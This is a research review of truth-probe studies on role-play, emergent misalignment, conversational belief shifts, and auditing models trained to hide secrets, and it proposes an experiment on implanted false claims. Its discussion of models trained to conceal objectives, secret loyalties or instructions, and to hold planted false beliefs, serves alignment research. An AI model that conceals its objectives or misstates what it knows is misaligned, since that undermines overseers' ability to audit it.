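Two papers from 2026 use truth probes, which estimate from a network's activations whether a statement is true, to study what happens inside a network while it plays somebody who is wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues find that a network playing Charles Darwin mostly still represents Darwin's mistakes as false. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, find that a few turns of conversation can make a network represent false answers about a subject as true and true ones as false. These findings seem to conflict, but the two groups probed different models and different kinds of statement, at different places in the chat.

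### Fifteen people with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues chose ten historical figures, including Herodotus, Machiavelli, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five unnamed types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. Each persona has 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Half of each set is about the person's own field and half is about general knowledge of the period. The statements had to be short and make sense on their own, without "I" or "it is thought that".

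The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B these personas in four ways:

- *Prompting*: the system turn describes the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- *In-context examples*: the conversation opens with up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, which never mention the name.
- *Finetuning*: the model trains on 300 questions with answers in character.
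- *Character training*: the researchers write a short account of the character's voice and worldview, and another model answers questions in accordance with it. Llama learns to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones, then trains on passages in which the character reflects on itself.

For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, by training Llama on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, 6% of its answers to general open-ended questions were misaligned.

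When asked for its name, birthplace and so on, the prompted model answered as the character every time and the finetuned model did so 98.4% of the time. Even with 32 in-context examples, the model took on the right identity in only about half of its answers. It did so almost always for famous people but never for some obscure ones.

The researchers measured how the network represents a statement by putting the statement in a user turn and taking the activations at its last token. They rescaled the probe's output so that plainly false statements average 0 and plainly true ones average 1. The *lift* is how far a statement rises on this scale after training. They also tested behaviour in two ways. In one test, they wrote the false claim into the assistant's reply, as if the model had made it, and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they followed the claim with a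 question whose answer depends on it.

| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The finetuned model looks most like an actor. It talks like Darwin, but when someone challenges the aether it usually backs down, often without dropping the character. It is much more likely to defend true statements that Darwin would have accepted, which it does 64.9% of the time. The probe results are similar. After finetuning, the characters' false beliefs score 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements they would have accepted. Finetuning raised the score for the false beliefs by 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, which means the probe never scored them as plain falsehoods. Many of them are, after all, ideas that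 educated people once found convincing.

Prompting and in-context examples don't change the weights, but both lowered the probe's scores for most statements. Scores fell less for the character's own false beliefs than for the matched falsehoods, and with prompting this was true for all 15 personas. But the two kinds of falsehood still ended up with similar scores, so the character's beliefs were still not scored as true.

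### What the three lifts measure

The lifts in the table are not directly comparable. The +0.124 for character training comes from layer 30 of Llama's 80 layers, and it is the rise for the character's false beliefs minus the rise for matched falsehoods. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56 and is a rise with nothing subtracted. At layer 56, the difference is +0.201 for character training and close to zero for finetuning.

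Sturgeon and colleagues trained their original probe on plain text, then tested it on statements in the chat format. At layer 56, it gave the true statement the higher score in about 92% of true–false pairs, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. The +0.201 result from layer 56 is therefore more trustworthy than the +0.124 result from the earlier layer.

The figures in the last row of the table also cover different sets of statements. The researchers tested the misaligned model on 13 categories of statements. The +0.28 is the average for only two, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56% and 82% cover all 13, including harmless ones with statements like "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned model readily defended these harmless statements too, although their probe scores had risen by only 0.01. Sturgeon and colleagues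 therefore think the behavioural tests measure a general rigidity, not something specific to misalignment. But they don't think the model simply refuses to back down, because it defended falsehoods more often than true statements it had made (56% against 35%).

For the finetuned characters, the probe and the behaviour agree more closely. The model defended about 7% of the statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak, but it held for 14 of the 15 personas.

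### When the direction of truth turns

Training can rotate the direction along which a truth probe measures. To see how far, researchers fit a new probe to the trained model and compute the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Training | Cosine at layer 56 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 0.82 | 35° |
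| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 55° |
| Character training | 0.40 | 66° |

If the direction separating true from false statements had turned by 55° and the statements were one unit apart along it, the old probe would measure a gap of only 0.58, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each trained model. But a new probe can pick up something other than truth, so they tried the old one as well. With the old probe, the lift for atrocity denial rose from +0.29 to +0.48. The effect of emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on refitting the probe.

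The result for character training is less certain. The difference of +0.201 shrinks to +0.04 with the original probe. Keeping the original direction but resetting 0 and 1 using the trained model's own scores for false and true statements raises it to +0.39. All three figures are positive, so the character's false beliefs probably did move towards the true end of the scale, but how far they moved depends heavily on how the scale is set.

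The new probe might only have been detecting which ideas belong to the character's century. To test this, the researchers found the direction that best separates what the character would have believed from the matched falsehoods, and removed it from the activations. After the removal, 61% of the difference remained.

That direction separates the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy and is almost exactly at right angles to the direction of truth. The network seems to represent what Darwin would have thought, or at least what sounds like his century, separately from what is true, as one would expect if it can write Darwin's errors without representing them as true.

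Character training also lowered the probe scores of truths that the character's period rejected, relative to those of truths it accepted, although this didn't show up with the original probe. Prompting, in-context examples and ordinary finetuning didn't lower the scores in this way. The trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

### A new worldview, or one more character?

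Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a persona the network already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes the network's worldview. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. A model trained on answers by Ada Lovelace defended her false beliefs 3.3% of the time, while a misaligned model trained on the same number of examples of bad medical advice defended its falsehoods 45.8% of the time. The medical subject matter doesn't explain it either, because a smaller model trained on insecure code showed the same pattern of increases, with atrocity denial increasing most.

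They also cite how far the truth direction turns, contrasting a cosine of 0.58 for the misaligned model with 0.97 for finetuning. But the 0.97 is from layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine for finetuning is 0.82, and the direction turns furthest under character training, which they consider an intermediate case. A large turn is therefore not good evidence that a worldview has changed.

The new worldview would also be rather narrow. In the misaligned Llama, probe scores rose by 0.16 for false statements about conspiracy theories and by 0.13 for false statements ranking human groups by intelligence. They rose by only 0.03 for endorsements of violence and hardly moved for ordinary facts. The network may have come to represent history differently, or its assistant may have become a particular sort of extremist. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in the second way, as training that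 changes which character the assistant is. On their account, the misaligned model is also playing a part, but unlike the model playing Darwin, it needs no prompt to do so. The probe scores fit both explanations, since a probe may register what the current speaker accepts.

A later experiment weakens the case for a reshaped worldview. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport. After training on mildly wrong arithmetic solutions, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The less the model believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

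They then trained the model on one false version of a news event at a time, using 12 events. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false version and never admit it was false. Another came from a model that had read a description of a world where the false version was true, including its consequences. The researchers removed the instructions and descriptions before training. Misalignment was highest where a truth probe still scored the true version well above the false one, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. For 11 of the 12 events, the answers based on the world description caused less misalignment, and in most cases the probe's scores suggested that the model had come to believe them.

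The models that accepted the falsehood showed the least emergent misalignment, whereas one would expect them to show the most if it came from accepting a false picture of the world. The persona explanation fits this result better, because someone who keeps asserting what they know to be false is a liar, and training on a liar's answers makes the assistant more like one. The result doesn't refute Sturgeon and colleagues, though, because they tested statements about dictators, which the medical training never mentioned, while Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the claims in the training data. A model might learn to give bad medical advice while still representing it as false and, as a side effect, come to represent praise of Stalin as somewhat truer.

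*Knowingly Wrong* also gives a reason to be careful with probes. After training on wrong arithmetic and trivia, the model's multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right answers, but the truth probe became less able to distinguish the wrong ones from the truth. Going by the probe, misalignment in the first experiment grew as the model came closer to believing the falsehoods, but in the second it was greatest where the model believed them least. The paper explains the first result using the multiple-choice probabilities and the second using the probe. Because these two measures of belief can disagree, a rise in the probe score, including the +0.28, is not enough to show that a belief has changed.

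*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether emergent misalignment is a robust phenomenon. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature, and a worldview that changes so easily would not be very deep.

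### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Murray Shanahan, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", filled in the assistant's reply once as "Yes" and once as "No", and read the activations at that word.

They summarise the probe's scores as a margin. If φ(q, a) is the score for answer a to question q, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, then

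margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

with the sum running over all questions. Suppose that "No" scores 4 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −3. That question adds 7 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3, and the probe now favours the wrong answer. Anything that raises or lowers both answers equally cancels out. This is useful because one of the conversations they studied pushed all the scores down.

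Their first probe failed a simple check. They told the model that it was opposite day, so it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question, and showed it two examples. The model's accuracy on general questions dropped from 99% to 11.8%, as intended, but the margin also turned negative. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the answer the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day versions of the questions, still labelled by the facts. To classify those correctly, the probe had to separate what is true from what the assistant had been told to say.

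The new probe is better, but it could still be tracking what the speaker believes rather than what is true. Someone who follows the rules of opposite day knows the truth and says the reverse. Using such cases trains a probe to disregard insincere answers, but not to distinguish a sincere speaker who is right from one who is wrong.

### Conversations that turn the probe around

The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, from an earlier publication, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. After each conversation, they asked Gemma about the topic discussed and about unrelated facts. The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly.

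| Questions | Before any conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What the model is | 90% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's margins followed the same pattern, staying roughly the same for general facts but becoming negative for the subject of the conversation. The result was similar when the researchers held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself instead of replaying one. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma showed weaker changes, and the 4-billion-weight version showed hardly any.

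In another test, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin for questions about consciousness shifts in opposite directions depending on whether the network is writing the believer or the sceptic. A network's beliefs about its own consciousness are unlikely to change with every message, so Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the shifts reflect the role it is playing rather than a change in its knowledge or beliefs.

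A change of role can also partly undo the effect. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user says this was an evaluation and asks the model to report anything problematic. The scripted reply criticises what came before. The margin for chakras then moved well back towards the correct answers but didn't become positive.

Stories had much less effect. In these tests, the user asked for a story, the model wrote one, and the questions came afterwards. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun left the margins almost unchanged. One about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test moved them somewhat more. But the ordinary assistant answered the questions, rather than a character in the story, so this experiment doesn't show how the network represents facts for characters.

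The effect of the probe's direction on the model's behavior also depends on the conversation. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction that makes the model more likely to say "yes" when they push the activations along it before the answer. After the conversation about chakras, the same push made "no" more likely, but after the one about consciousness it worked much as it had without any conversation. So even a direction that reliably changes the answer in a short chat may not have the same effect in a long one. The researchers note that they tested only a few conversations, and that asking the question may itself change the role.

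### Opinions that shift without a role

A conversation can change a model's stated views even if nobody asks it to play a character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, risky requests and politics before and after tasks such as debating or reading. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant information. Grok 4's answers on political issues shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long political texts.

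The shifts affected actions as well as words. When GPT-5 had to complete a task by choosing between tools that implied different positions, it changed its choice in 40.6% of cases after debate. Stated opinions moved early in a conversation and then levelled off, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

The specific arguments in a text seem to matter less than one would expect. When Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences closest to each topic in conservative books, Grok 4 still shifted on 90% of the questions in that test. The most relevant sentences on their own did not reliably produce the same effect as the whole text. They conclude that the general framing of the material causes most of the shift. Even without its sentences on gun control, a long conservative book gives a network a good deal of evidence about what kind of speaker is likely to come next.

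They measured only answers and actions, and left the activations to later work. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that changes like those in Gemma may explain such shifts. If so, when the assistant's answers change over a long conversation, it may sometimes have changed roles without anyone asking it to. The comparison is limited, however, because people dispute whether a dilemma has a right answer, while most speakers agree on the boiling point of water.

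### Do the two papers conflict?

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Where the probe reads | The end of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn |
| How the role comes about | A description of a person, or training | The assistant has taken a position over several turns |
| What they test | Claims from the character's field and period | The subject of the conversation, and unrelated facts |
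| Result | Little change from prompting or finetuning | Reversal on the subject, little change elsewhere |

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference. The larger Gemma models changed more than the smaller ones, so if size were the cause, the 70-billion-parameter Llama should have changed even more.

The result probably depends on where in the conversation the probe is applied. When a user states that the aether transmits light, the claim is the user's, whether or not Darwin would agree. But when the assistant answers "Yes" as Darwin, the answer is Darwin's own, and information about whether it suits him can help the network predict what comes next. Sturgeon and colleagues say that their results don't change significantly when they put the statements in the assistant's turn, but the appendix they cite describes a different check, so the question is still open.

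The two cases also differ in whether the context discusses the claims. Darwin's prompt mentions natural selection and geology but not the aether, whereas the conversation with Gemma is full of assertions about chakras. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's output for a sentence depends on the sentences before it, often including ones that should make no difference. When they moved the representation of a premise along the probe's direction, the representation of the conclusion moved too. The direction therefore seems to help the model infer what follows from the context. If the context describes a world where chakras have power, many claims that are false in our world follow from it.

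Content can't be the whole explanation, because the margin swings back and forth as the two copies argue, even though both sides' claims stay in the context. The speaker is what changes from one message to the next.

The meaning of some of Gemma's questions also depends on who is answering. If the "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" is a character who has conscious experiences, "yes" is the right answer, just as it would be if someone asked Darwin whether he had sailed on the *Beagle*. A network could therefore reverse its answer without changing what it represents as true about language models. The statements about aether and germs avoid this ambiguity because they don't contain "you", and questions about chakras probably have less of it.

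The conversations may simply turn the direction of truth, as training does. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the direction from false to true answers with and without a relevant text in the prompt, using four models with between 3 and 12 billion weights. The two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closer together in the middle ones, but they never coincided. A text that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction further than one that agreed with it.

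This kind of turning would weaken an old probe, but the direction would have to turn by more than 90° to make the probe's margin negative. If the direction turned that far for every statement, the margin for general facts would also become negative, but in Gemma it stayed positive. The network must therefore represent statements about the subject of the conversation differently from other statements.

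The papers are compatible. The context hasn't discussed Gemma's general facts or Llama's aether, and the representations of both stay roughly the same. The reversals occur where a speaker has committed to an answer. To test this explanation, researchers could have the network play Darwin, let him defend the aether for several turns, and then read the probe on his own "Yes" to the aether and on a user's statement about it. If the explanation is right, his "Yes" should look true, while the user's statement should still look mostly false.

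### What this means for a single stock of beliefs

Gemma's stable representation of general facts is weak evidence that all personas draw on one stock of beliefs. A spiritual teacher and an assistant would both agree that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so the result would be the same if each had its own set of beliefs. The prompted and finetuned characters are better evidence because they disagree with modern science. The network writes their opinions fluently, yet its representation of those opinions barely moves towards truth. One would expect this if the network had one stock of facts and a separate record of who believes what.

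The reversals in Gemma do count against a simpler version of the idea, that a single probe can read the network's beliefs whoever is speaking. As a possible explanation, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that networks have a general direction for truth alongside more specific ones for particular domains, and that post-training increases the separation between flattering lies and other kinds of falsehood. A network could then use one set of facts and still mark truth in several ways, so a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on some of the others and fail badly on the rest.

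Character training and emergent misalignment suggest that training can alter the stock itself, but Sturgeon and colleagues didn't check how far the change extends to other speakers, because they tested each character-trained model with that character's prompt still in place. The +0.201 therefore doesn't show whether a model trained as Darwin now represents the aether as truer in general or only while playing Darwin.

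Implanted claims raise the same problem because Slocum and colleagues apply their truth probe at the end of the assistant's answer, and Gemma's representations changed with the role at that kind of position. A probe that classifies 450°F as true there may only be detecting that this assistant stands by the figure. Applying the probe to the same claim in the words of a speaker who never took that position would help settle this.

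## Does an implanted claim survive outside the assistant role?

A researcher who runs the model directly can test whether the cake claim has spread beyond the assistant. They can start the user's next message, perhaps with "I set my oven to", and see whether the network finishes it with 450°F or 350°F.

The closest work to this test is on models trained to keep secrets. Researchers train a model on some information, train it to deny having that information, and then try to extract it. Since they know what they put in, they can check which speakers reveal it.

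### Letting the user tell the secret

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. They suggested that such a model might disclose more when it writes the user's side of the conversation. The training examples for secrecy show an assistant declining to reveal the objective, so the network may learn reticence as a trait of the assistant and not apply it to a user.

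In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried this on three kinds of secret. For the first, they finetuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions that users ask about themselves, where the best answer depends on the user's gender. When a user asks how much iron they need each day, the assistant gives the amount for most women (18 mg) in one version of the training and the amount for most men (8 mg) in the other. The training never states the user's gender, so the network has to infer it from the replies. Another 150 examples show the assistant refusing to tell users their gender.

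The training worked, in that the finetuned models did about as well on 400 two-choice questions as an ordinary model whose prompt stated the user's gender. But when a user asked directly, the assistant claimed to have "no information about your gender".

The researchers questioned the user instead. They wrote a message in which the assistant said its programming prevented it from guessing but the user surely knew. They began the user's reply with "For your information, I am:" and let the network continue. A smaller model, the auditor, read the result and guessed the secret.

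One of the other two secrets is an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in the style of a telegram. It is written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow such instructions without ever revealing their content. The other secret is a word, such as "gold", that Gemma gives hints about but never says.

| Secret | Assistant, ordinary answer | Assistant, opening supplied | User, opening supplied |
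|---|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| The encoded instruction | 13% | 96% | 97% |
| The secret word | 1% | 4% | 7% |

The percentages show how often the auditor guessed right, except for the encoded instruction, where they show how closely the best of its five guesses matched the real instruction. For gender, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The user revealed the first two secrets almost every time, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had predicted, but the middle column suggests that their explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. When the researchers made the assistant begin with a phrase like "The gender I've concluded for you is", it revealed the secret nearly as often as the user did. The refusals seem to depend more on how the answer begins than on who is speaking.

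The user's small lead doesn't mean much either. For the gender secret, the researchers chose the user's prompt from 100 combinations of ten user openings and ten assistant messages, but chose the assistant's opening from only ten. The wording also mattered a great deal. The ten assistant openings scored between 45% and 88% on the questions used for choosing, so testing only one opening for each speaker could have led to very different conclusions about roles, depending on the openings tested.

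### How much the user's answer proves

If the training had changed only the assistant's replies, the network would have been as likely to make the user a man as a woman, and the auditor would have been right about half the time. A general lean towards one gender can't explain the 98%, because that figure averages over models trained on female users and models trained on male ones. So information that the network had learned from the assistant's replies was available when it wrote the user's.

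The score doesn't measure how strong the effect was, because Cywiński and colleagues took only the network's most likely continuation each time. A network that gave "woman" a probability of 0.55 would have scored as well as one that gave it 0.99.

It also matters that this secret is about the user. A network that has seen hundreds of conversations with women may expect its users to be women, and users know their own gender. An oven temperature, by contrast, is a fact about the world that the assistant, the user and the grandmother with her recipe card might all know or get wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that how much a model's belief varies with context probably depends mostly on what the belief is about, and less on how the model acquired it. If that's right, a result about a user's gender may not carry over to a claim about cakes, even with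 the same training.

The encoded instruction is even weaker evidence, because it is in the prompt, where any speaker could use it. The result therefore shows nothing about how the network stores what it has learned.

The secret word is a more interesting case because the user isn't supposed to know it. In the training conversations, the user guesses "diamond", "platinum" and "copper", and the right word never appears. A network that tracked who knows what would let the assistant know the word and make the user guess wrong. But the assistant, who does know the word, scored only 4%, so the user's 7% isn't a sign of such tracking.

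Cywiński and colleagues think the training suppressed the English word. When they supplied the start of the assistant's reply and also asked for the word in another language, the model disclosed it far more often. If they are right, the same suppression affected the user's line, although the user had nothing to hide, so in this case the user mainly inherited the assistant's inability to say "gold".

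The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to analyse the gender models' activations at words like "I" and "my" in the user's questions. From descriptions of the components the autoencoder found, the auditor guessed the user's gender correctly 87% of the time on direct questions that the assistant usually refused to answer, and 85% of the time on ordinary questions. When the descriptions came from the untrained model, the auditor's accuracy on ordinary questions was only 50%.

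The network therefore represents the user's gender while it reads the user's words, before the assistant replies. This fits the idea that the information is not confined to the assistant, but doesn't prove it. The network can use whatever it computes at the user's words when it later writes the assistant's reply, so it might represent the user's gender at that earlier point only so that the assistant can give the right advice about iron.

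*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests that the form of the training matters. It used 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to some country or a habit of deferring to the user, which the models don't admit to when asked. Auditors found these behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Perhaps documents spread information more widely through the network than conversations do. But training on synthetic documents can also make a model keep bringing up the subject of those documents, which makes the hidden behaviour easier to detect.

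### Stories, characters and plain text

A limited search found no published test in which an SDF model writes stories or plays characters who would rely on the implanted claim. Sturgeon and colleagues came closest with their historical characters, but those characters made mistakes the real people would have made, which the network had learned about in pre-training.

Among other practical tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked their models to create a web page with an example baking recipe. The recipe doesn't read like a chat reply, and a different author might have written it. But the assistant still produces it at a user's request, so a temperature of 450°F could be the recipe writer's figure or the assistant's.

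Some evidence comes from text with no chat around it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after finetuning, using ordinary web pages unrelated to the training. The method subtracts the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens and averages the differences over 10,000 pages. The result is a constant shift, which the researchers translated into words. For a small Gemma model trained on false claims about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". The researchers also added the shift to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write something like a baking manual.

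Of the 33 finetuned models in the study, 20 were trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The researchers gave these clues to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as a version of GPT-5 that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

So SDF changes the network even where there is no assistant. But the traces show only a topic, and "culinary" would appear whether the network represented the 450°F claim as true, false or part of a story. According to the paper, the cause may be a form of overfitting, in which the network learns a bias towards the subject that all its training documents share. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the models then learned the intended claim less well.

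Characters could provide better evidence by mistakenly revealing knowledge they shouldn't have. If a simulated Darwin mentions the double helix, the network has probably drawn on information that it also uses for other speakers.

Researchers could also test whether an implanted claim leaks into roles where it doesn't belong. They could have the network play a diplomat giving an interview in 2015 and count how often she mentions Indonesia's supposed withdrawal of its BRICS application in 2025. That rate means little by itself, because an SDF model may bring up the subject it was trained on whoever is speaking. Researchers should compare it with the rate for a real event of about the same date and importance. If the diplomat mentions the real event in 3% of interviews and the invented one in 4%, the network handles them alike. If she mentions the invented one in 30%, the training has made the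 network bring up the subject too readily, and we learn little about what it believes.

Claims about recent events also give a practical reason to test speakers other than the assistant. Slocum and colleagues found that when they asked about events after the knowledge cutoff, the untrained model declined to answer about half the time on the grounds that the event was too recent. The SDF models still declined about 20% of the time, and the published scores cover only the answers they gave. Declining like this is part of how the assistant describes itself. A newsreader in a story has no knowledge cutoff, so the network could have her state the claim where the assistant might decline. For this class of claims, testing only the assistant may underestimate how much the network has absorbed.

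### When invented things start to seem real

Testing a claim within a story has a further problem, because the network must distinguish real things from invented ones to write realistic fiction, and SDF seems to weaken that ability.

Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a fill-in-the-blank (cloze) test from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues' *Grafting* (2026). They asked the model whether something was real or fictional, wrote "It is" as the start of the answer, and read the probabilities of the next word. For a thing e, the score is

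p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)),

which they averaged over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. If "real" has a probability of 0.6 and "fictional" 0.2, for example, the score is 0.75.

One list has 24 famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts and the planet Tatooine. Another has 24 that the researchers made up, including a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. Each is paired with something real of the same type, so orrenite goes with olivine and the Ondari with the Irrawaddy. The *separation* is the average score for the real things minus the average for the things paired with them. It would be 1 for a model that always told them apart and 0 for one that couldn't tell them apart at all.

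| Things tested | Model | Score for real things | Score for the others | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| | Ordinary SDF | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| | Ordinary SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

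The rows for ordinary SDF are averages over 25 models, each trained on a single false fact. Separation fell almost entirely because these models accepted invented things, whose average score rose from 0.008 to 0.343, not because they doubted real ones. Even with only 24 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95% interval for ordinary SDF runs from 0.534 to 0.705 and the original model's starts at 0.848.

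The cause is probably the style of the documents. To make a false claim convincing, they cite nonexistent studies, experts and institutes, always with complete confidence. A network trained on thousands of such documents will predict them better if it treats unfamiliar names as real. The prompt-conditioned model, which is meant to believe whatever stands between two markers in its prompt, was also trained on many documents of this kind, but always after the markers. It may therefore have learned to treat unfamiliar names as real only when the markers are present, and the cloze test doesn't use them. Its training also included ordinary requests answered by the original model, which may have helped.

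Sutradhar and Roger trained each ordinary SDF model on 10,000 documents about its fact. Adding web pages to the training data, as Slocum and colleagues do, might limit the damage.

A competent writer keeps to real-world facts except where the story changes them. If a baker in a model's story sets her oven to the implanted temperature of 450°F, the model might be treating that temperature as a real-world fact. But it might also write the line because it has become readier to accept any confident claim. This would be less of a problem in stories about Hogwarts, since the models still mostly recognise famous fiction. But researchers who write stories for a test will usually make up new names and places, which SDF models have the most trouble with.

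One can correct for this by using false claims that the training never mentioned. As an invented example, suppose that bakers in stories set their ovens to 450°F for a cake 1% of the time before the training and 60% afterwards. Suppose also that an unrelated false claim, such as that bread dough should rise in the freezer, goes from 1% to 25% when another character in the story has mentioned it. If the cake stories contain a similar mention, about 24 of the 59 extra points for 450°F could reflect a general readiness to go along with things, leaving 35 for the claim itself.

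The story form may also raise the score. Sutradhar and Roger note that their models act on false facts more often when those facts are in a narrative style. Their observation concerns facts in the prompt, but it is still a good reason to leave the claim out of the story and see whether the network supplies it.

### The missing experiment

The same limited search found no study that follows one implanted claim through the assistant's turn, the user's turn and a character's lines, and compares it with a matched fact the network really knows, though most of the parts for such a study exist.

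Researchers could start by using the method from Slocum and colleagues to implant one claim in each model. They should remove any training documents that contain dialogue, stories or chats, so that the network can't learn the claim separately for bakers in stories.

The same claim would then go through at least six roles. In each, the text stops just before the temperature.

| Role | Example for the cake claim | A real baking fact should |
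|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | A reply to a question about sponge cakes | appear |
| User turn | A complaint about a dry sponge | appear |
| Plain document | A recipe page with no chat around it | appear |
| Present-day baker in a story | She turns on the oven for a birthday cake | appear |
| Baker who rejects the claim | He tells his apprentice what he uses instead | be absent |
| Character who couldn't know | A cook in 1650, before Fahrenheit devised his scale | be absent |

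As in the cloze test, researchers can read the probabilities of 450 and 350 directly and divide the first by the sum of the two. They don't need a second model as judge, and the assistant can't refuse. This ratio also distinguishes 0.55 from 0.99, which taking only the most likely continuation does not. For the cook in 1650, who shouldn't give any Fahrenheit temperature, the share of all continuations that mention the claim is a better measure.

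The results for the secrets show how much the opening words can matter. Researchers should write perhaps 20 openings per role before seeing any results, then average over all the openings instead of searching for the one that works best. They would also need about three known facts to compare with each claim. For the cake claim, these might be about meringues, bread and pastry. Researchers can then summarise each claim by D, its distance from the known facts.

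Several controls would guard against the mistakes that earlier experiments make likely:

- *The original model*, which shows what each speaker said before the training.
- *A model trained on the true version*, with as many documents about cakes at 350°F. If its users and bakers also start talking about ovens more often, the documents' subject is responsible, and not the false claim. Sutradhar and Roger already store a true counterpart for each of their false facts.
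- *False claims the training never mentioned*, tested in the SDF model to measure its general credulity. The cloze test should accompany them, before and after training.
- *A model told to pretend*, with the claim in its system prompt. If it produces the same pattern in all six roles, the pattern can't show that SDF does more than pretence.
- *A model trained only on assistant replies that state the claim*. This is the likeliest way to produce a claim that stays with one speaker, and so a check that the test could detect one.

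A further control would be to implant the claim without involving the assistant. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which concerns the transfer of beliefs between versions of a model, trained both Qwen3-14B and its base model on synthetic documents about false facts. The base model has no default assistant. If researchers transplanted what it had learned about ovens into the chat model, and the assistant then used 450°F, the figure couldn't have been learned as something that assistants say.

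Two separate sources of noise determine how large the experiment has to be. One is the variation between prompts. To detect a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. If users mention a known fact 90% of the time and the implanted claim 80% of the time, n comes to 196. So 200 prompts per role, made from the 20 openings in ten different settings, would be enough to notice a gap of ten percentage points. Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers can only reduce the noise. But prompts that share an opening will tend to give similar results, and this pushes the number up again.

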